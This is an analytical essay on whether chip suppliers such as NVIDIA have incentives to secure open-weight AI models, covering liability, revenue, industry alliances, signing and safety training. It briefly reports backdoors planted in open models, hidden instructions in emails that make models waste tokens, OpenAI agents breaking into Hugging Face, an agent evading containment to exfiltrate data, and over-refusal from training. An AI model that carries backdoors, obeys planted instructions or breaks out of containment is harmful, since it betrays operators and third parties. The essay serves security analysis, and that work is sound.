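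Legal liability looks like the weakest of the pressures on a chip maker, because the developer, whoever removed the safeguards and the attacker all stand between the chip and the victim. NVIDIA tells investors, when discussing smuggling, that it doesn't have physical control of its products after sale, and it could say the same about misuse. Artzi notes that it is useful to have a liable party to turn to when a model breaks into your systems. After the July break-in Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI, and by Artzi's account it proposed a settlement worth $100 million. If criminals had used a downloaded model, there might have been nobody to approach. Alexander expects lawsuits over AI-assisted hacking to target the companies that allowed the breaches, which would leave suppliers' liability unchanged.

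Governments could change the law, as the history of cash machines suggests. Anderson and Moore say liability should go to whoever can best manage the risk. For attacks launched from hijacked computers, Varian suggested charging the operators of the networks that the traffic came from, because they could press their users to install protection or supply it themselves. A cloud company has similar power over a customer who attacks others from a rented machine, but a chip maker has much less over a processor it sold two years ago. Insurance would also be a problem. Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could buy any if the law made software sellers bear the risks of their products, and a popular open-weight model could likewise cause losses in many places at once.

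Reputation matters most when the supplier's name is on the model. An attack with one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models would embarrass NVIDIA, whereas an attack with a Chinese model running on NVIDIA chips would mainly embarrass the model's developer. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a major misuse could turn public opinion against open models and endanger openness. But that damage, like a crackdown, would affect all suppliers, however careful they had been.

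The threat of regulation could push s much higher, even above 100%, because a government may respond to an attack with restrictions that cost the industry more than the attack cost its victims. Alexander predicts that if an AI-assisted anthrax campaign killed two people, the government would "go into panic mode and ban everything". In the invented example, a 10% chance of a ban that cost the supplier $20 billion would be an expected loss of $2 billion, equal to all of the extra profit. A supplier that took this risk seriously would have a strong reason to be careful.

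But Alexander also expects governments to act only after the first serious harm. That would suit the signatories of the letter NVIDIA helped to lead, who favour protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". A supplier would then profit now and face a penalty later, if at all.

Executives also do not always bear the cost of regulation. When new US export controls hit one of NVIDIA's chips in its 2026 financial year, the highest revenue target in its executives' bonus plan automatically fell from $190 billion to $160 billion. The adjustment made no difference, because revenue came to $215.9 billion, and executives who hold NVIDIA shares would still lose money if regulation hurt the company. But the plan protected part of their pay from the kind of loss that is supposed to make a supplier careful.

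Together, these pressures probably give suppliers enough reason to pay for cheap safeguards, but they are much less likely to make a supplier oppose a very profitable release.

### Motives, arguments and standards

Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that a bad motive doesn't make an argument false. NVIDIA would profit from wide access to AI models whether or not that access helps defenders, so its profits don't settle the question. Anderson's own work doesn't support dismissing openness because of who is selling it. In a longer version of their survey, Anderson and Moore describe his 2002 result that, under certain assumptions, opening up a system helps attackers and defenders equally. Which side gains in a real case depends on how closely the system fits those assumptions.

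Motives matter more when a company writes a standard. Readers can check the letter's arguments, but a standard involves many judgements that outsiders rarely see, such as which tests are adequate and who is fit to carry them out. Anderson describes this problem in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. Under an earlier American scheme, the government tested products it would rely on. Under the Common Criteria, the seller paid for the evaluation and so had a reason to look for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputes over these evaluations and found the scheme unsatisfactory in every one. Disputed cases aren't a fair sample, but sellers had the same incentive in every evaluation. Anderson and Moore note that some later certification services were also meant to forestall more expensive government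 regulation.

Developers of closed models have their own interests too. Artzi says it is easy to explain OpenAI's and Anthropic's opposition by the threat that open models pose to their valuations, although he adds that the security arguments "are not invalid". Amodei denies that he wants to protect Anthropic's business, and argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop misuse. He does want to stop sales of powerful chips to China, a step that would cost NVIDIA money and slow some of Anthropic's competitors. These interests are a reason to be cautious about letting closed developers write the rules, but they don't increase the share of the harm that a compute supplier bears.

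## How far suppliers' revenue depends on open-weight models

Supporters and critics of suppliers as stewards both assume that open-weight models increase sales of computing power, and NVIDIA tells its investors that they do. But suppliers can benefit from these sales without depending on them, and some would lose much more than others if use of open-weight models declined.

### Why a free model can sell chips

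In his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*, the programmer Joel Spolsky argued that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". Miami's hotels, for example, benefit from cheap flights because more people visit and need somewhere to stay, and fares fall furthest when many airlines sell much the same thing. Spolsky thought IBM supported open-source software because it was becoming a consulting business, and customers who paid less for software could pay more for consultants.

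For a chip maker, the model is the flight and the chip is the hotel room. Whether a cheaper model really sells more chips depends on what it replaces. Suppose a company pays a closed developer $1.00 for a batch of work. The developer spends $0.40 on computing power to run the model and another $0.20 on computing power to train the next one, so suppliers receive $0.60. If the company switches to an open-weight model of the same size, it pays $0.40, all of it to suppliers. They are now $0.20 worse off on each batch, and gain only if the lower price leads the company to do more than one and a half times as much work. If the open model is so efficient that a batch takes only $0.10 of computing power, the work has to grow more than sixfold. (The open model's developer buys chips for training too, but it has to find the money somewhere other than the sale of access.)

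Investors had something like the second case in mind in January 2025, when stocks fell after an efficient open-weight model from DeepSeek raised doubts about how much hardware AI needed. NVIDIA's sales have grown enormously since then. This shows that chip sales can grow quickly even when cheap models are available, though it doesn't show that open weights caused the growth.

A supplier gains most clearly when an open-weight model does work that no closed model would have done, for example at a hospital that won't send patient records to an outside company.

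Suppliers can also make complements themselves. *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2007) examines how Intel decided when to do so. Intel wanted plenty of software and devices that needed faster processors, but did not believe it had the skills to enter every such market. It therefore needed other companies to invest, and they had good reason to fear that Intel would later enter their markets and squeeze their profits. To reassure them, Intel gave some groups the job of raising demand for processors without having to make money from the complements, while separate groups ran complementary businesses for profit. It also gave away technology for connecting other companies' products to its own.

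NVIDIA wants many model developers to build on its chips, but it also publishes models that compete with theirs.

### NVIDIA's customers

NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ended 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion. The company's finance chief, Colette Kress, who is also its interim chief executive, breaks the figures down by type of buyer in a commentary that accompanies the results. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) give the same split:

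| Buyers | Revenue | Share of total | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | $60.1 billion | 52% | 71% |
| AI clouds, industry and other enterprises | $47.5 billion | 41% | 195% |
| Edge computing (outside data centres) | $8.2 billion | 7% | 42% |

None of these lines separates open-weight models from closed ones. The second is a poor measure of the open-weight market, although it includes businesses and governments that run models on their own machines. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, also counts the developers of leading models among these buyers, and the smaller cloud companies in the group rent chips to anyone. Many customers of hyperscalers also run open-weight models on rented machines.

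Data on how much people use open-weight models help somewhat, but the best public figures are a year old and disagree. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. It found that by late 2025 open-weight models were handling about a third of the tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. That share is probably too high for the market as a whole, because OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch between models, but it also leaves out models that companies run on their own machines. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a large stake in Anthropic, put the open share of business use at only 11%, down from 19% a year earlier. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source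 AI gap* likewise judged that Western industry was leaning towards closed models.

If spending on chips followed these shares, open-weight models would account for between $12 billion and $36 billion of NVIDIA's data centre revenue in the quarter. Both figures probably overstate NVIDIA's dependence on these models. Many chips are used to train closed models, and open-weight models often need less computing power for each token. Without open-weight models, some of their users would also have turned to closed ones, which need chips too. If half of those users had switched and used the same amount of computing power, the extra revenue from open-weight models would fall to between $6 billion and $18 billion, which is a large sum, but NVIDIA would still be a very large company without it.

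### The $26 billion for open models

In March 2026 Wired linked NVIDIA to a plan to spend $26 billion over five years building open-weight models. The Decoder attributed the figure to a regulatory filing and reported that executives had confirmed the plans to Wired.

The sum matches an entry in NVIDIA's filing for the quarter to 26 October 2025, but there the company described it as $26 billion it had promised to pay cloud companies over several years. About $6 billion was due in each of the next two financial years, with smaller amounts after that. The total had previously been $12.6 billion, according to NVIDIA's financial commentary. NVIDIA expected to use the capacity for research and development and for DGX Cloud, its service for renting out computing power. It did not mention open models in that passage, and it noted that the cloud companies could sell some of the capacity to other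 customers, which would reduce NVIDIA's bill.

NVIDIA's later wording supports Wired's account more than the original does. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, NVIDIA listed $29 billion of cloud commitments and wrote that they support development of its open models and its self-driving software. It separately listed $36 billion for agreements under which cloud companies buy its hardware and NVIDIA promises to rent capacity that they can't sell to others. Some of the original $26 billion may have been for such deals, since the 2025 filing put all the cloud agreements under one heading.

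The $26 billion is therefore best read as a bill for rented computers. A large but unknown share of it goes to open-weight models. It also leaves out spending on staff and any work on NVIDIA's own machines, so it is not a complete budget for those models.

NVIDIA can easily afford this. The most expensive year on the July schedule is financial year 2028, at $8 billion, which is less than 2% of annual revenue at the latest quarterly rate. With a gross margin of about 75%, NVIDIA would recover that $8 billion from roughly $2.7 billion of extra sales a quarter, or 2.5% of its data centre revenue. So open weights could be a small part of NVIDIA's business and still be well worth subsidising. NVIDIA may also get some of the money back, since the cloud companies it rents from are often its customers.

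### Nemotron and its coalition

Much of this development effort goes into NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Nemotron 3 Super, which came out alongside the news of the $26 billion, has 128 billion parameters. On benchmarks run by the firm Artificial Analysis, it did slightly better than OpenAI's gpt-oss and about as well as Anthropic's small closed model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, but worse than a similar-sized model in Alibaba's Qwen family. NVIDIA had also finished the first stage of training a 550-billion-parameter model.

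NVIDIA's open-weight models have several commercial uses. Kari Briski, who runs the company's generative AI software, told Wired that building them helps NVIDIA test its computing, storage and networking equipment and plan future hardware. According to The Decoder, NVIDIA tunes the models for its own chips so that people who adopt them have a reason to stay with NVIDIA. The models also give Western companies an alternative to Chinese models, which might otherwise lead developers towards Chinese chips.

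In March 2026 NVIDIA launched the Nemotron Coalition to build further models with other developers (NVIDIA, 2026). The eight founding members were Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. Mistral and NVIDIA were to develop the first model together on DGX Cloud, while the others could contribute data, tests and expertise. NVIDIA planned to publish the model and base its Nemotron 4 family on it.

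This looks much like Intel's strategy. NVIDIA enters the market for models but gives its models away and shares the work with companies that might otherwise see it as a threat. Mistral, which sells its own models, gets computing power and a shared foundation to build on, and NVIDIA gets another capable model that runs well on its chips. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads some of NVIDIA's AI research, told Wired that it was "in our interest to make the ecosystem diverse and strong everywhere".

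The purchase of Hugging Face makes this strategy harder to sustain, because chip makers that compete with NVIDIA also depend on the site. Huang promised that Hugging Face would support other companies' chips and would not require users to have NVIDIA's. Gawer and Henderson would expect this kind of reassurance from a supplier that needs other companies to keep investing. The promise will be easier to judge once NVIDIA owns the site. NVIDIA expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*.

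### Closed developers as customers and investments

Closed developers also buy vast amounts of computing power, directly or through cloud companies. In its results for the quarter to October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) highlighted a partnership in which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of NVIDIA systems. In August 2026, NVIDIA agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an OpenAI affiliate at a data centre site in Ohio. In return, the site will host only NVIDIA's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

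NVIDIA will pay under that guarantee only if the affiliate defaults in certain ways, and the exposure will build up in phases from the financial year 2029, so it is a different sort of commitment from the $29 billion for cloud services. Even so, NVIDIA has agreed to risk much more to secure one closed developer's business than it has promised to spend on computing power for its own open models.

NVIDIA has also bought shares in closed developers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it had already signed a letter of intent that gave it an opportunity to invest in OpenAI. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*, reports that NVIDIA now has investments in both. The $58.1 billion, spent in the nine months to 25 October 2026, is nearly 12 times what NVIDIA spent in the same period of 2025. The total includes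 investments in developers of leading models, companies that finance infrastructure and other private firms.

These holdings give NVIDIA a reason, though probably a weak one, to worry if free models take customers from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its shareholdings produced net gains of $1.8 billion in the latest quarter, compared with operating income of $77.5 billion, so it has much more to gain from selling chips than from its shares. Consistent with this, NVIDIA helped to lead the July letter and Huang defended Chinese models in public, although Anthropic disagreed with both.

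NVIDIA's interests favor open-weight models less than its advocacy suggests, because closed developers are important customers. The company would lose far more if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped buying chips than if either lost some business to an open-weight model that runs on the same chips.

### Shortage now, risk later

Complement theory assumes that a supplier can meet extra demand. In November 2025 Huang said of NVIDIA's processors that "cloud GPUs are sold out", and a year later Kress told analysts that suppliers were "working feverishly to build more". When NVIDIA can already sell every chip it can get made, a new customer for an open-weight model mostly takes a chip that somebody else would have bought. NVIDIA then gains only if it can charge more. Its gross margin rose only from 73.4% to 74.8% over the year, so if it did raise prices, higher costs offset most of the gain.

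Open weights may therefore add little to NVIDIA's profit in the short run. In the external-harm model, a supplier is easier to deter when its extra profit is small.

But chip makers have to plan years ahead. NVIDIA's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Of the July total, $267 billion falls due by the end of financial year 2029. NVIDIA can cancel or change some of these orders, but it will need many customers for the rest. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that NVIDIA was "double exposed" to a slowdown because both its chip sales and its investments would suffer.

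NVIDIA could also lose its biggest customers. Tunguz points out that hyperscalers are racing to replace its hardware with their own chips, whereas buyers in the other group build none. He regards a varied customer base as NVIDIA's best defence. Fortune (2026) reports that Kress expected customers other than hyperscalers to provide roughly half of the data centre business, but their share fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in the following quarter, as NVIDIA became more selective about financing smaller cloud companies.

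Open-weight models help with this problem because they let a bank, a government or a small cloud company offer AI services without first training a leading model. Few of those customers could design their own chips. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's $12.93 billion Hugging Face acquisition validates open weight models* (2026) suggests that NVIDIA bought Hugging Face partly to broaden the market beyond the leading developers. The price fits that explanation, since Estrada (2026) calculates that it is about 86 times Hugging Face's annualised revenue of roughly $150 million and sees it as payment for a strategic position. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) also describes the purchase as a way for NVIDIA to gain more control over the software that AI developers use.

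Open weights therefore seem to matter to NVIDIA mainly as insurance. That supports the argument that suppliers can consider security over the long term, but it also makes NVIDIA more likely to object to a rule that blocks only a few releases, because the company would judge the rule by its effect on how many developers choose open weights over the coming years. That effect could matter far more to NVIDIA's revenue than the chip sales from one model.

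Huang's departure may do little to change this. NVIDIA announced his resignation on 12 November 2026, and Kress has since promised that the company's ambition and commitments will stay the same. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, notes that NVIDIA's product plans run to 2028 and its supply agreements to the end of the decade. A new chief executive might talk about open weights less often, but will still have a large supply of chips to sell.

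### Suppliers with different interests

Open-weight models give AMD and Intel a way to win customers from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's lead rests partly on CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, because moving work from CUDA to another company's chips takes effort. The developer of a closed model decides which chips it runs on, but AMD or Intel can adapt an open-weight model to its own chips and invite customers to switch. Because of this incentive, which NVIDIA lacks, AMD and Intel are likely to support open-weight models and software that works on any chip.

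The two companies' signatures on the July letter fit that prediction, but signing had almost no downside for them. They would face a harder choice if a security standard relied on one company's chips, for example by accepting only that company's attestations. AMD would probably object if the chips were NVIDIA's. Intel's position is less clear, because NVIDIA agreed in 2025 to invest $5 billion in it.

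Google earns revenue when a customer runs an open-weight model on its cloud, but less than it would hope to earn if the same customer paid for Gemini. One would therefore expect Google to publish models that attract developers while keeping its best ones closed, as it has done with Gemma and Gemini. One would also expect it to support open-weight models only half-heartedly. Its late signature on the letter fits that expectation, though opposing open-weight models would have been just as consistent with its incentives.

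A standard that restricted only the most capable open-weight releases would be a better test. It would do Google little harm as a developer and would hold back some of Gemini's competitors. If Google opposed it, its interest in selling computing power, or a sincere belief in openness, would have to outweigh its interest in protecting Gemini.

Microsoft's views are harder to predict from its investments. It has put billions of dollars into OpenAI, yet it coordinated the letter before OpenAI signed. This is probably because its cloud business can rent machines to users of both open and closed models.

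Open-weight models can help Huawei win customers from NVIDIA. US sanctions limit Huawei's business abroad, and developers know its software less well than NVIDIA's, but a popular Chinese model that runs well on its Ascend chips would show customers that they can do without NVIDIA. Huawei therefore has a commercial reason to support Chinese open-weight models in particular, and its release of some of its Pangu models as open weights is consistent with that.

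The evidence on how far this has worked is mixed. The Decoder mentions a report that DeepSeek had trained a new model entirely on Huawei's chips, but also others that it was still training on NVIDIA's. An earlier attempt to use Huawei's chips had failed because of unstable performance and immature software.

Free models that run best on Huawei's chips increase demand for those chips, which compete with NVIDIA's. NVIDIA can respond by making Chinese models run well on its own chips or by publishing alternatives such as Nemotron. A strict security standard that applied only to American developers would make it harder for NVIDIA to publish alternatives, and could push some users towards models that help Huawei. NVIDIA therefore has a commercial reason to resist such a standard, even if it would prevent much misuse.

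## What supplier-led security standards require

Compute suppliers have moved quickly from praising open-weight models to advising others on how to run them safely. Between July and December 2026, NVIDIA and its partners launched an alliance for open security tools, a guide to the risks of open-weight models, a collection of tests and a system for containing AI agents. NVIDIA had already written a risk assessment for its own models in 2025. Most of this is advice and free software for companies that run models, and little of it is a standard in the strict sense, with requirements an auditor could check.

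### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter. The roster in Futurum Group's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones* has 35 logos, while NVIDIA's founding post lists more than 120 organisations, including Microsoft, Amazon, Intel, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic did not join, according to *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance* (Sweezy, 2026). AMD, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers, such as Z.ai and DeepSeek, are not on the list either.

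Members have contributed several tools. Hugging Face's Safetensors is a file format for weights that prevents a risk in some older formats, which can hide code that runs as soon as a user loads the model. HPE contributes to SPIFFE and SPIRE, which give AI agents and other programs a cryptographic identity so that a company's systems interact only with programs it has authorised. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell supplies digitally signed patches for open-source software. NVIDIA's contribution, NOOA, is a research framework for building agents whose behaviour is easier to test and trace.

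These tools mostly protect the company that uses them. Microsoft's MDASH, which uses several AI agents to find bugs, debate them and prove that an attacker could exploit them, may do more for outsiders. If it finds a flaw in widely used software and somebody fixes it, everyone who runs that software is safer. NVIDIA says that finding and fixing such flaws is part of the Alliance's purpose. These fixes make software harder to attack, but they do nothing to restrain the attacker's model.

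The founding post requires very little of members. NVIDIA writes that openness needs "strong safeguards, clear rules against malicious misuse, rigorous evaluation and rapid remediation", but the post doesn't set out the rules or mention a charter, voting procedures or a test of compliance. NVIDIA's firmest request is that governments treat open models and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities".

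A security standard needs somebody to decide what counts as compliance and what happens to a member that falls short. Companies can share tools without making those decisions, and many useful open-source projects have started with less formality than this group. Futurum Group warned buyers against reading too much into the membership list, which is good evidence that companies can coordinate but not that open models are the safer choice for defenders.

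### Checking where a model came from

Microsoft and NVIDIA went into more detail in a joint paper on how companies should manage the risks of open-weight models. Scovetta (2026) introduced it on Microsoft's security blog on 16 October, in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. According to Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the joint paper lists 30 types of risk under five headings: bias, harmful content, cybersecurity, data protection and the way people interact with AI.

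Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that a company running an open-weight model may have to supply the safeguards itself. Somebody may also have changed the model's files before the company got them. Fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its safeguards without reducing its performance, so a company that only checks whether the model works may not notice that the safeguards are weaker.

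Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior". In practice this means checking a digital signature, which works roughly as follows:

1. The developer runs each of the model's files through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string.
2. The developer lists the file names and their hashes in a small document called a manifest.
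3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the developer should have, and publishes the signature alongside the model.
4. The user checks the signature with the matching public key, which anyone can have. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact manifest.
5. The user hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. If they all match, the files are the ones the developer signed.

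If an attacker alters the weights, the hashes no longer match the manifest. If the attacker also edits the manifest to match, the signature becomes invalid, and producing a new one requires the private key. The scheme can still fail if the attacker steals that key or persuades the user to accept the wrong public key.

The reason to do this before testing is that tests show only how a model behaves on the inputs somebody thought to try. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a back door in a small open model. When triggered, the model disclosed a project's credentials. The researchers thought that "almost nothing you run today would notice". Separately, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting back door by slightly changing a model's built-in memory.

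A signature check would expose a back door that somebody had added to a developer's signed model, but not one the developer had put there. Signature checks also help less with the many altered copies in circulation. Compression changes a model's weights, so a company that downloads a version compressed by a volunteer can't check it against the original developer's signature. The company needs a signature from the volunteer and some reason to trust them.

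Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk. Companies can still use the model, so the advice has little effect on developers who don't sign unless customers start to insist on signatures, as large customers may well do. Signing costs developers almost nothing and loses compute suppliers no sales, so it is the kind of measure suppliers have an incentive to support.

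### Model Risk Bench and the training of Nemotron

On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and tools that builds on its work with Microsoft. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *助力AI管控* (2026), the suite combines shared definitions of risks, methods for measuring them and techniques for training a model to reduce them. A company can use it to look for a weakness, train the model and test again. Cisco contributed tools for tasks such as protecting personal data and tracing a model's origin. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is developing monitors with NVIDIA that look for signs of harmful intent in a model's internal activity.

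Scale AI, which sells data and training for AI models, has published detailed results. *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) explains how the company trained two of NVIDIA's open-weight models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, to behave better in several of the risk areas that Microsoft and NVIDIA had listed.

A good safeguard has to stop hostile users without making the model useless to everyone else. A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing everything, so FORTRESS, Scale's test for dangerous misuse, matches each kind of dangerous request with similar harmless ones that the model should answer. It has 500 prompts of each type. *FORTRESS* (2025), the paper behind the test, points out that the knowledge needed to make a chemical weapon can also help people protect themselves from one.

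Scale first trained Lightning on examples of good responses to dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts, then taught it to prefer better answers to worse ones. For Bolt, it used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour. In the table of main results, "Thinking" is a mode in which the model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

| Measure | Model | Before | After |
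|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score on dangerous prompts, thinking on (lower is better) | Lightning | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Risk score on dangerous prompts, thinking off | Lightning | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Over-refusal score on harmless prompts, thinking on | Lightning | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| Requests to profile people that the model declined | Bolt | 8% | 59% |
| Planted instructions to waste tokens that the model ignored | Bolt | 47% | 93% |

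The training reduced Lightning's risk score by about 41% with thinking on and 32% with it off. The first stage lowered the score from 25.8 to 20.8 without increasing refusals. The later stages lowered it to 15.3 but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Lightning's accuracy on a graduate-level science test did not fall.

The trained model scored 38.1 with thinking off, which is worse than the untrained model's 25.8 with thinking on. Users who control that setting can weaken the protection without changing the weights.

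The profiling results were better for legitimate users. Bolt learned to decline requests to sort people by guessed traits such as religion or national origin, and it still completed 99.8% of the lawful versions of the same tasks. It also generalized beyond its training, declining 54% of profiling requests in two areas that Scale had left out of the training data. These gains look much larger than the improvements of 6% in content safety and 7% in security that NVIDIA reported for its earlier safety recipe for AI agents, but the tests differed, so a direct comparison is unreliable.

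Scale wrote the tests, did the training and sells the service, so outside checks matter. It reports in *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) that even before the extra training, Lightning gave fewer harmful responses than comparable open models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Ubicloud, a cloud company, found Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, safer than Nemotron 3 Ultra and two other open-weight models. The open models sometimes gave an acceptable final answer after writing the forbidden content in their reasoning. If Scale's test grades only final answers, it counts such responses as passes, and its scores with thinking on may overstate safety.

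All of Scale's headline scores are for models as Scale left them, and its summary gives no score for a model that someone later tried to retrain. That test matters most for misuse of open weights. Such retraining could be cheap, judging by Scale's own costs. The profiling training took 27 chip-hours and cost about $186. It used NeMo RL, an open NVIDIA library that anyone could use to reward the opposite behaviour. An attacker may not need to retrain anything, because the version of Lightning that scored 25.8 is available on Hugging Face.

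Scale was mainly trying to prevent misuse by a model's users. In its example, an analyst at a defence agency asks a model on an isolated network to summarise reports of an accident at a chemical plant, and then asks how to cause one. The analyst can type questions but presumably can't change the model. Training works reasonably well against that sort of misuse, and the agency has good reason to pay for the training because the analyst is its employee.

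The agency would have an even simpler reason to pay for protection against wasted tokens. Attackers can hide instructions in an email or support ticket that make a model produce pages of useless text at its operator's expense. Scale reports that training Bolt to ignore such instructions cut the cost of running the model by more than 70%, "so in this case the safety work paid for itself". Deployer security is most attractive to the customer when it saves money like this. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that suppliers only support measures that sell more computing power, since a model that ignores these instructions uses less.

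### Containing AI agents

On 28 September, NVIDIA (2026) released the Open Agent Safety Platform for AI agents that run for long periods and use tools such as databases and web browsers. It applies to agents built on closed models as well as open ones. ABC News' *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents* (2026) links the release to a series of incidents at AI companies, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The platform's partners include Microsoft, IBM, SpaceX and Anthropic, which had stayed out of the Alliance. OpenAI, Google and Meta were not on NVIDIA's list. Anthropic's decision to join suggests that companies that disagree about open weights can agree on containment.

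NVIDIA reasons that an agent can drift from its instructions because of an ambiguous prompt, a bug, a missing tool or simply a long task. According to *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform With 100 Industry Partners* (Abinaya, 2026), the company doesn't want safety to depend on the agent following instructions, so it puts controls outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't change or bypass them. *NVIDIA Launches Open Agent Safety Platform to Put Guardrails Around Autonomous AI* (Bosch, 2026) describes software containment combined with independent hardware monitoring.

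Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a customer database, and the agent tries to send part of the database to an outside website. The software should block the connection. If the agent bypasses the software, a monitor on a separate chip should still be able to detect the traffic and raise an alarm.

It is harder to tell how far the platform depends on NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA calls the design open and presents it as a reference, a worked example that others can adapt. The design has more than 100 backers, including other chip companies. But the software half centres on NVIDIA's OpenShell, and the hardware half needs suitable chips. The obvious candidates are data processing units, which handle a server's network traffic separately from its main processor. NVIDIA sells these as BlueField, and AMD and Intel make similar products. The platform is fairly neutral security engineering if the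 monitoring works equally well on all of them, but if it works properly only on NVIDIA's, it gives customers a security reason to keep buying from NVIDIA, the kind of lock-in that Anderson and Moore warned about.

Containment protects customers, and it could also reduce accidental harm to third parties. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face, and better containment might have prevented the attack. The platform's controls would not stop deliberate misuse, because they work only if the person running the agent wants to restrain it. The people who attacked the European telecoms company wanted their agent to break in. They would have had no reason to install the platform, or could have installed it with rules that allowed the attack.

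### NVIDIA's rules for its own models

The oldest of these documents is the only one that clearly applies to a supplier's own releases. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), written by four NVIDIA employees, describes how the company assesses its AI models under rules that apply from August 2025. It states that NVIDIA was not developing frontier models at the time, but that the company's process could handle one.

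Supplier-led security standards define a frontier model as a general-purpose model that is more capable than the most advanced models in existence, so very few models would ever qualify. An open-weight model that is as good at hacking as the best closed model of four months earlier would not meet this definition, although criminals could find it very useful.

NVIDIA gives every model a level from 1 to 5 based on its intended use, its abilities and how independently it acts. The highest of the three scores sets the level. At levels 1 and 2, engineers only have to document their test results. Level 3 adds documented safeguards and periodic reviews. A level 4 model needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit, and a level 5 model needs approval from an independent committee, such as NVIDIA's AI ethics committee.

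A model like Nemotron is hard to place on this scale, so its level depends largely on how the assessor describes it. Generating text counts as level 2, whereas a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" counts as level 5, and a general-purpose language model arguably fits both descriptions. An agent that acts without a user's approval is also level 5, but when a model's weights are open, the user often decides whether to build such an agent.

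The detailed assessment scores each hazard with this formula:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4 and each of the other factors from 0.5 to 2, so the total runs from 1 to 64. Hazards score higher if they are permanent, sudden, hidden and random. A very unlikely disaster with all four features scores 16 (1 × (2 + 2) × (2 + 2)). A very likely problem that comes and goes, develops rapidly, is hard to detect and is evenly spread also scores 16 (4 × (1 + 1) × (1 + 1)).

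The formula has no term for how many people a hazard would hurt or how much they would lose. A flaw that could cost strangers $50 billion gets the same score as one that could cost a customer $5,000, if the two are equally likely, sudden, lasting and hard to spot. Simkin and colleagues say that the exact scores matter less than comparisons between hazards, and that NVIDIA would also test frontier models against extreme scenarios. But comparisons that ignore the size of the loss can still rank hazards wrongly, and size matters most for hazards like the misuse of a capable model.

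NVIDIA does consider external harm, listing hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the hazards of frontier models. It admits that it has fewer ways to reduce risk once people can download a model. On its own website, where people can try models that NVIDIA runs, it can record their use, limit the number of requests and restrict inputs and outputs.

In one example from the assessment, a model that could spread disinformation starts with a risk score of 49. Blocking harmful prompts, limiting the rate of requests and adding a hidden watermark to the output lower the score to 5. Most of that reduction could disappear for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the prompt filter and the rate limit, and may be able to remove the watermark.

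NVIDIA also allows a level 5 model to move down to level 4 if the company tests it for a narrow use and then uses technical controls to restrict it to that use. This makes sense for a model inside a car but much less for published weights, because users can change what the model does.

Engineering teams choose their own safeguards, because NVIDIA considers it infeasible to impose specific ones across so many different models. The levels determine who has to approve a release, and those people judge which test results are bad enough to stop it.

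NVIDIA promises to review the assessment regularly, but it is unclear whether the company has revised it since August 2025. A revision would be timely because NVIDIA expects to release Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027 and advertises "frontier accuracy" for tasks including coding. Skill at coding tends to help with hacking too. Given how it describes the model, NVIDIA should be able to explain whether its rules for frontier models apply.

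### How the requirements compare

The table sorts the main requirements by whom they apply to and which kind of security they mostly provide.

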